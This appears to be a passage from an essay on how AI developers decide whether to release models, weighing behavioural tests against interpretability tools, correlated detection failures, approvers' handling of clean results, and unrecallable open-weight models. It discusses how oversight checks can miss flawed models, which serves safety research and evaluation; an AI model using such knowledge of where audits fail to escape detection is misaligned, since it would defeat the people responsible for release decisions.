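The easiest question to study is whether different tools make different mistakes. Researchers could collect models with natural flaws, confirmed by experiment or later use, and run both behavioural tests and interpretability tools on earlier versions of them. Suppose the behavioural tests missed 40 flawed models, and an interpretability tool with a sensitivity of 60 percent caught 24 of them. That is the number expected if the tools' errors were independent, and it would strongly support Nanda's position. If the tool caught only three or four, he should agree that it adds little to a release decision. Dung and Mai would then recommend more caution, since they argue that developers should move more slowly when their protections tend to fail together.

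People also disagree about whether approvers can properly discount a weak test result. A company could ask approvers to estimate the probability of danger before and after each test, then compare the change with what Bayes' rule implies. If clean results moved their estimates by about the right amount, the argument about false assurance would be much weaker. If approvers regularly treated a weak clean result as proof, even supporters of the tools should favor reporting only alarms to them. The company would also have to tell approvers less about when the tool had run, because they could otherwise infer a clean result from the absence of an alarm.

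The effect of having no tool is harder to observe because companies rarely publish their deliberations. A panel could record its provisional decision before seeing the tool's result. If the provisional decision were nearly always to release, the main danger would be ignored warnings, and critics of partial tools should probably worry less about clean results. If clean results often turned a refusal into an approval, supporters would need to show that the tool was sensitive enough to justify the change. Orgad and colleagues similarly propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They list Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 among their well-validated examples, but the company's published account does not show that its steering experiment on that model affected the release.

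People may disagree most about how bad a missed problem would be. Konrad and colleagues' plan depends on noticing harm and withdrawing approval before the harm becomes too great. That works for a hospital tool that gives poor advice to a few patients, but it may fail for a model that helps someone start a pandemic, or for one that can't be recalled because its developer has published the weights. Gradual release with imperfect tools would look more reasonable if serious faults usually followed smaller ones that monitoring caught in time. A severe incident with no earlier warning would be a strong reason to wait, even for people who now think delay does too much harm.
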